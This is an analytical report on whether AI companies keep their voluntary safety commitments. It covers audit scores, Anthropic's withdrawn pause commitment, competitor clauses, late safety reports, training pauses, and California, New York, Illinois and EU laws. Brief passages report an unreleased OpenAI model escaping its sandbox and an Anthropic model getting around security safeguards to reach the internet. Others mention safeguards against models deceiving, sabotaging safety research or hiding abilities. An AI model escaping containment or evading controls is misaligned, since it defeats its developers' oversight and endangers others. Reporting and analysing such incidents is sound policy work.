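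A description of a model's abilities also serves as advertising, and a list of forbidden uses takes little effort to write. Testing takes work, and the results can embarrass the company. The difference supports the prediction about easy promises, and visibility cannot explain it. But part of the difference may have innocent causes. The commitments allow companies to withhold results that would be irresponsible to publish, and a company with a weak model may have had few dangerous abilities to test for.

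### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute looks well beyond promises. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and groups 37 indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, press reports and outside benchmarks. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. (Z.ai is the company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.)

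Seven outside experts then graded the companies, with each expert grading the domains closest to their own field. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. "Existential safety" here means preparation for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Previous edition | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
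|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F |

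Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. If half of the evidence in a domain deserves an A (4 points) and the other half an F (0 points), an expert who weights the halves equally would give 2.0, a C. One who gives the F half three times as much weight would give 1.0, a D. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement among the experts or an average of very different grades.

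Small changes between editions also call for caution. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires. The institute also added indicators on major safety incidents and military use to the domain on current harms, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI's fall from D to F is larger, but may partly reflect missing answers, because xAI answered the survey for the previous edition and not for this one. The experts also criticised it for serious incidents, including sexualised images of minors that people made with its model.

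Grades for existential safety have changed only slightly. No company scored above a D in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). By summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had each reached a D+, even though the experts marked down several leading companies for weakening their pause commitments.

The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that it has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent researchers who share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators reflect its outlook quite directly: whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Someone who thinks these risks are exaggerated could reasonably discount the grades for existential safety, but there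 is less reason to discount the institute's records of which documents exist and who signed them.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to build in. The criticism is fair for some indicators. One rewards companies for preventing customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once the weights are public. But a company can release weights and still publish a safety framework, as Nvidia has done.

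### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to audit because one of the promises was to publish a document by February 2025. By December 2025, METR had counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published one. These were 10 of the original 16 companies and two of the four that joined later.

Six companies had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's count is still the latest to cover all 20 signatories, but the Future of Life Institute checked seven of them in June 2026 and found that Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework, 16 months after the deadline.

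Few of the companies missing the document have explained why. Mistral responded to criticism of its grade by defending open weights, but did not explain the document's absence. Z.ai defers to Chinese government guidance on extreme risks, which one of the institute's experts called "complete passivity". That may be too harsh a judgement of the company's overall conduct, since Chinese law requires AI providers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. But Z.ai made a separate promise at Seoul, and obeying domestic content rules does not fulfil it.

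Publication is also the easiest part of the Seoul promise to meet, since the rest covered risk thresholds and a pause commitment. METR compared the contents of the 12 frameworks as they stood in December 2025, and its categories allow a rough check:

- 9 of the 20 signatories (45%) had published a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities.
- 6 (30%) had published one with such thresholds and with conditions for halting both development and deployment. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

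METR's categories do not exactly match the wording of the Seoul text, so a lawyer might classify a company or two differently. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a strict reading at the deadline. It reported that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully met the promise. METR counts both Meta and xAI as publishers.

### What a zero or a one means

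A zero in the White House audit may mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it published no evidence of keeping it. Anthropic scored zero for limiting access to model weights because its policy describes tools for managing access but doesn't specifically mention the weights, though it may well restrict access to them in practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did.

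A score of 1 can be just as misleading as a 0, but in the company's favour. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew this, but they credited any constructive step, even where a company also did something that worked against it, because the commitment included no way to weigh the two against each other. Salesforce earned the same point for its part in a task force, based on a page from 2019, four years before it signed any commitment, so its promise can hardly have caused it to take part.

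The audit accepts only company documents, which treats every company alike but also lets companies control their own scores. The Future of Life Institute uses press reports as well, and these sometimes reveal a gap between a company's policy and its behaviour. Its experts gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy. They then lowered its grade because Meta had actively enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it, which the audit by Wang and colleagues could not have caught.

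The institute still has to take most company statements on trust. It lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" because Anthropic said so in the survey. It cannot judge how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough information.

Scoring companies on what they disclose can even penalise candour. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing fits with its internal use of new models. It said outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use, and did not advise any other company to do so. The others may do the same as OpenAI or worse, but outsiders cannot tell. A company that studies the grading might conclude that it should answer fewer questions.

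The grades for current harms depend less on company documents because they draw on benchmarks run by outsiders and on reported incidents. They only loosely match the grades for frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework and got a C- for current harms, while Meta has one and got a D-. Nine companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the experts warned that benchmarks cover only basic safety, but a company with a better document does not necessarily do less harm.

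### Why 53% in an audit is not 53% in orbit

ESA can check by radar whether an operator disposed of a satellite, so the result doesn't depend on whether the operator publicizes it. ESA's disposal rates leave out duties that radar cannot check, such as draining fuel tanks. AI auditors cannot independently check most of the promises they examine, but they still score them, using the companies' own descriptions.

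If operators dispose of 53% of their satellites in time, 47 of every 100 that retire will stay in orbit past the limit, and an analyst can estimate the collision risk they add. An average audit score of 53% means that Wang and colleagues found adequate public evidence for about 16 of the 30 indicators at a typical company, but the indicators do not all affect risk equally. A company that met every indicator except the three on model weights would score 90%, yet a thief could still copy its model and remove the safeguards.

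The audit average also depends on how the scorers divide the commitments into indicators. Wang and colleagues took seven indicators from the commitment on public reporting and two from the one on rewards for reporting flaws, so the public reporting commitment counts three and a half times as much. If each commitment counts equally, the average is 49%. Disposal rates also vary with the choice of denominator, sometimes by far more, but analysts at least count the same kind of event each time.

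A closer equivalent for AI would start from the occasions when a promise required a company to act:

*safeguard rate* = (releases with the required safeguards in place) / (releases of models that crossed a danger threshold)

If 20 models crossed a threshold in a year and outsiders confirmed the safeguards for 16 of them, the rate would be 80%. Models too weak to need safeguards would not count, like the satellites that fall by themselves. Nobody publishes such a rate for the industry. The companies set the thresholds themselves, and nobody independent was in a good position to confirm the safeguards until outside assessors began working inside a few of the companies.

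### Do better companies join, or does joining make them better?

The six highest scores in the White House audit went to the six companies that were then members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Its members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, averaging 69% compared with 45%.

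These two findings are nearly the same, because the July signatories were the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average of the September group, so the audit provides no evidence that signing early helped a company outside the Forum, though one company is too few to rule it out.

Forum members scored higher partly because membership itself earned them two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and other companies shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it must have another cause.

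Membership could have improved conduct. The Forum publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies keep their voluntary commitments, and members can learn from one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 and averaged 78% in the audit. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, seven months before the audit's evidence cutoff, and each scored 67%. We would expect this gap if the benefits of membership took time to appear.

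We would also expect this if the founders had been better prepared all along. Wang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation, that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better to begin with. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so lack of time is a poor excuse for the September group. Wealth does not explain the scores either, since Apple scored 13% and could easily have afforded to do better.

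An audit from a single date cannot show whether joining the Frontier Model Forum improves a company's score. Researchers could score Amazon and Meta as they were before they joined, and compare their progress with that of similar companies that stayed out, such as IBM and Nvidia. They would still struggle to measure the benefits that members keep private. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, but according to the Future of Life Institute, it did not reveal which companies had shared what.

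The same problem will affect any audit of the September 2026 White House accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All six had already published a safety framework after Seoul. An auditor who compared them with the rest of the industry next year would probably find they did better, even if the accord had changed nothing.

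## What happened to AI pledges under competition

An audit from a single date cannot show whether a company keeps a promise once doing so becomes hard. The history of individual pledges is more useful, because companies publish successive versions of their safety frameworks that outsiders can compare. Anthropic's framework has the longest history. It contained a stronger pause commitment than most, and Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

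### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It also promised to pause training and release if it could not put the next level in place in time.

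The most demanding levels, ASL-4 and above, were mostly undefined. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and planned to define the higher levels once it understood the risks better. It also hoped that governments would by then be helping with safeguards that no company could manage alone.

A footnote also allowed an exception to the pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, describe how the exception widened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. From October 2024, an ordinary competitor could trigger it. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but would then have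 to press the US government to act.

In October 2024, Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one had left too little time for good tests. It disclosed several lapses, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

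Anthropic said it made the May change because biological misuse was more likely to come from people getting around a public model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights. That may well be right, but the company was judging its own promise, and it relaxed a standard in the same month it began applying it.

The ASL-3 standard is still the best evidence that the original policy worked. To meet it, Anthropic developed automated filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company credits the policy with making such safeguards a condition of launch. So a promise that required real work took effect while Anthropic was competing for customers, though the company describes the cost as reasonable.

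### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pause commitment with a list of measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a second list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take but will not promise to take alone.

Its main argument is that AI risk is a collective action problem, in which a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. The total risk depends on every developer. If a careful one pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

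Anthropic gave other reasons as well:

- Its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.
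- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

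These reasons do not all support the same change. The collective-action argument supports making the promise conditional on what rivals do. But Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly the situation where a safeguard is impossible to build. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write clearer ones, or to act cautiously when in doubt, as Anthropic says it did.

The collective-action argument was also a forecast. Anthropic withdrew the pause before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The economic models partly support the forecast. In Gan's simulation, a company that slows down alone reduces risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

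Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic no longer promised to make such a case, and only recommended that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the new threshold.

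Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Nothing in this history shows that it trained or released a model that its policy forbade at the time. But it removed the duty shortly before the duty might have applied. A satellite operator could likewise keep a perfect compliance rate by rewriting its disposal plan in the last year of a mission.

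### What Anthropic kept and what it added

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, but gave up promises about future ones. For example, protecting model weights against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry.

In exchange, the company promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The report must assess the overall danger and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. If the company's case for going ahead rests largely on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

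Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it does not regard as hard commitments.

Anthropic has kept these promises so far. Its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself by comparing the system's findings with those of outsiders it pays to report flaws. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important, although the Trust can also ask for one.

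Much therefore depends on what counts as highly capable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) says a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If computing power and better methods together normally multiply the effective scale of models by 9 in a year, doubling the speed would mean multiplying it by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

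The July revision added that steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that steady progress suggests the trend will continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of a rapid acceleration. But a company could hand over much of its research to AI and still stay below the threshold. Version 3.4 was still in force on 2 December 2026.

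### The three competitor scenarios

An appendix to the current policy describes what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Could an outsider tell that it applied? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic leads.** It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will. | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. | Hardly ever. The answer depends on unreleased models at Anthropic and all its rivals. |
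| **Rivals have strong safeguards.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument. | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay development and release until it does. | Partly, if every rival publishes its argument. |
| **A rival adopts a better measure.** The measure is significantly better than Anthropic's and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay anything. | Often, if the measure is public, although the costs may not be. |

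Only the first two situations can require a delay, and both depend on a model meeting Anthropic's definition of "highly capable". Shortly before its stock-market listing in November 2026, the company announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. To judge whether Anthropic now had to delay, an outsider would also need to know how close each rival was.

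The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in the most ordinary kind of race, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and a single company without a strong safety argument rules out the second situation. In such a race, under the policy, Anthropic only "would strongly consider" pausing. Version 3.1 had already clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

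Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies, so the default matters. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what rivals are doing, the old policy would have kept the stronger safeguards, but the new one does not require them.

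### Was it a broken promise?

Critics can cite Anthropic's own description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people understood the commitment as binding. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic failed to correct that impression and lost some people's trust as a result.

Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, but it improved as they studied the details. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind if it ever had to pause. It could keep the promise on paper but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency instead. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

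Still, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of a pause commitment would have caused a scandal, but a Risk Report that admits to high risk and defends the release will probably cause a much smaller one. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

Dropping a promise openly is better than breaking it in secret, but it does not address the critics' main complaint that the promise lasted only while it was easy to keep. The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic did so. This case suggests that a promise with that condition gives rivals and the public little assurance about what a company will do when restraint becomes difficult.

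Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Its chief executive has since done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would govern the pace of development. Critics still disagree about how much credit the company deserves. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised it for sometimes doing the right thing at substantial cost, but thought a leaked draft of its proposed legislation was not clearly better than nothing because the draft would have overridden so much state law.

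### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI had a similar clause before Anthropic's rewrite. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

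This clause is easier for outsiders to check than Anthropic's appendix, because the public acknowledgement would at least tell them that OpenAI had used it. But the least careful developer sets the reference point. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 2. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. If a third company then cited OpenAI's new level to justify lowering its own, one careless release would have led two other companies to weaken their safeguards.

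Google DeepMind took a similar position a year before Anthropic did. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. Whether Google DeepMind adopted them might depend on what other developers did.

Meta's definition of danger depends on what rivals' models can already do. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, committed the company to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if Meta could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta's no longer enables the scenario uniquely. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model achieves little when an equivalent is freely available. But two companies that release similar models at about the same time could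 each cite the other's model to argue that its own is not unique.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 instead contained a number that does not depend on rivals. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. Outsiders could test that in principle, although xAI chose the queries.

Critics have also accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but that dispute turned on a new California law.

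### Late and missing safety reports

Publishing a safety report is far easier than pausing, but companies have sometimes published late. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model. It published the model card, a short document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. That August, a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

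xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, denied that it had skipped tests for dangerous capabilities. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework by about three months.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate report, saying it was not a frontier model. This was consistent with the White House commitments, which covered only models more powerful than any yet released when OpenAI signed them.

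The delays by Google and xAI count against the simple version of the prediction that companies keep visible promises that take little effort. Both companies launched models before their test reports were ready. They published the reports after public criticism, so visibility may have helped. The delays still matter because people had been using the models for weeks before outsiders could read about the tests.

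### Support for a pause if others join

In 2026 the leaders of the three most prominent Western developers spoke in favour of slowing down together. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the company might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals.

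Anthropic's policy commits it to delays if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants companies and democratic governments to control the pace of development instead.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

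Anyone trying to turn these statements into an agreement would have to settle several points:

- **Who has to join.** Hassabis's condition covers every country. A single Chinese laboratory, or a company that has not signed anything, could keep it from ever being met.
- **What stops.** A pause could cover training, the use of new models inside the company, or only public release.
- **How companies would check on one another.** In the repeated game described earlier, restraint lasts only if each side can detect cheating soon enough, and training runs are easier to hide than product launches.
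- **What would end it.** A pause could last a fixed time or until companies met a safety standard, and someone would have to judge whether they had.

Without answers, the statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. A company that preferred to race, and was confident that its rivals would never agree to a joint pause, would make the same statements as one that sincerely wanted the pause. The statements would be more informative if a company named the rivals it was waiting for and the checks it would accept.

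### Companies that slowed down alone

Two companies have slowed training without waiting for the others. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training in September after a model got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

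Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had postponed training its next model until at least January. He described this as a precaution, not a response to any incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic may extend it if its security and alignment work has not progressed enough. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others from its model-building teams.

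Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants all developers to observe a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, roughly four to six times as long.

It is hard to say how much either company sacrificed by slowing down. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so pausing a training run may have freed capacity it needed for paying customers. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after its announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is better evidence of a sacrifice.

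Both companies also had selfish reasons to be careful. A model that escapes its sandbox can damage its developer's own systems, and competitors can benefit from stolen weights. Satellite operators similarly clear their own altitude to protect their own fleets. Even so, the slowdowns contradict the strongest form of the collective-action argument, that no company can risk slowing down unless the others do.

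### Moonshot's weaker hacker

The Chinese developer Moonshot accepted a measurable loss in capability to limit misuse. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about 83% of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

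Moonshot published the weights in November. Filters like Anthropic's offer little protection once anyone can run a model on their own computers. Teaching a model something it never learned is harder than getting around a filter, but someone with enough data and computing power could still do it.

Moonshot showed restraint under competition in that it released the weaker version of its model, and that version did well. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), it led all open-weight models on an independent index on 3 December, which also suggests that Moonshot's sacrifice was modest. But the released model, which scores 81%, is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced, so the danger to everyone else increased, though by less than it might have.

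### The cases by cost and outcome

| Promise or decision | Cost to the company | Promised beforehand? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Low | Yes | Kept so far |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Low | Yes | About three weeks late |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Moderate | Yes | In place since May 2025, with an exemption for some insiders |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Potentially very high | Yes | Withdrawn before it applied |
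| Support for a joint pause | None until others agree | Only conditionally | Untested |
| Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material | Modest | No known promise | Carried out |
| OpenAI's training pause | Unclear | No known promise | Carried out after an incident |
| Anthropic's training delay | Unclear, possibly substantial | No | Under way |

The economic models predicted that companies would keep promises that cost them little and drop those that cost a lot. Promises made in advance roughly followed this pattern. The restraint that may have cost companies the most in 2026 came from decisions they made at the time, when they could judge the cost and choose how long the restraint would last. Such decisions reduce risk, but rivals cannot plan around them as they could around a dependable promise.

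These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often AI companies show restraint. Companies publicise their sacrifices and critics publicise the failures, so the cases omit firms that quietly cancel a dangerous project or shorten their tests to meet a launch date. There is also no count of the occasions when a company could have held back and did not, so even an accurate list of slowdowns would not give a rate. Most of the cases involve a handful of Western companies, and three of the eight rows above concern promises by Anthropic alone, so they provide little evidence about developers that have promised nothing.

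Anthropic's delay could become a more informative case. The company has said it will wait longer if, in January, it is not satisfied with its safety work. If a rival releases a clearly stronger model before then, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend the delay while losing customers, a choice it never faced under its pause commitment.

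## Laws and outside assessors for frontier AI

Anthropic could withdraw its pause commitment because nobody outside the company could enforce it. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now given some safety promises legal force, mostly by requiring companies to follow documents they write themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have also invited outside assessors to work in their offices.

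### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

California was the first American state to pass a frontier AI law. *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The law also requires transparency reports, sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Companies normally have 15 days to report an incident.

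The law therefore requires companies to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents, but sets no level of safety that a model must reach. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds. It can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A comparable rule for orbital debris would require operators to bring each satellite down by a date they chose themselves and could change by announcing a new one.

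California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to publish a framework or report an incident, according to the law firm Steptoe. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, which works out to about $1 million every 26 minutes.

Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, of The Midas Project, describes the new document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. A company has a reason to divide its promises this way, because a precise promise in the legal document is more likely to lead to a fine than a vague one.

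New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the business news service The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The bill the legislature first passed would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits this ban, which would have been closer to a safety standard.

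Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, is similar but will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 to check what they do. No other state had adopted such a requirement as of July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much the audits achieve will depend on the frameworks. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the framework is so easy to satisfy.

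The European Union's AI Act formally requires more. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce risks that could spread across society, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did that year, but the Act still applies to them. Signatories must write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it helps reduce risk. So Mistral could sign the code and still have no published framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026.

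The code also leaves companies to define how much risk is acceptable. The Act's penalties are much heavier than California's, though. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

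### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could replace the state laws with a single national one, or forbid them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House needs Congress or the courts to override one.

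A proposal made to Congress on 20 March 2026 would override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that it contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. Meanwhile, Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, and by November New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover.

A national law could still suit both companies and the public. Companies would have one set of reporting rules, and the public would lose nothing if the federal duties were at least as strong as those they replaced. The March proposal did not include federal duties that strong.

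### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. That rating triggers additional safeguards under OpenAI's framework.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing a model without some of the safeguards its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that these safeguards are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. It said a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without supervision. But OpenAI also called the framework's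 wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

The two sides disagreed about whether one condition triggers the safeguards or two. OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But the company explained this reading only when it released a model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards. According to Gallagher, it also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Without such a measure, it may never be clear that the safeguards are required. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the original wording was unambiguous.

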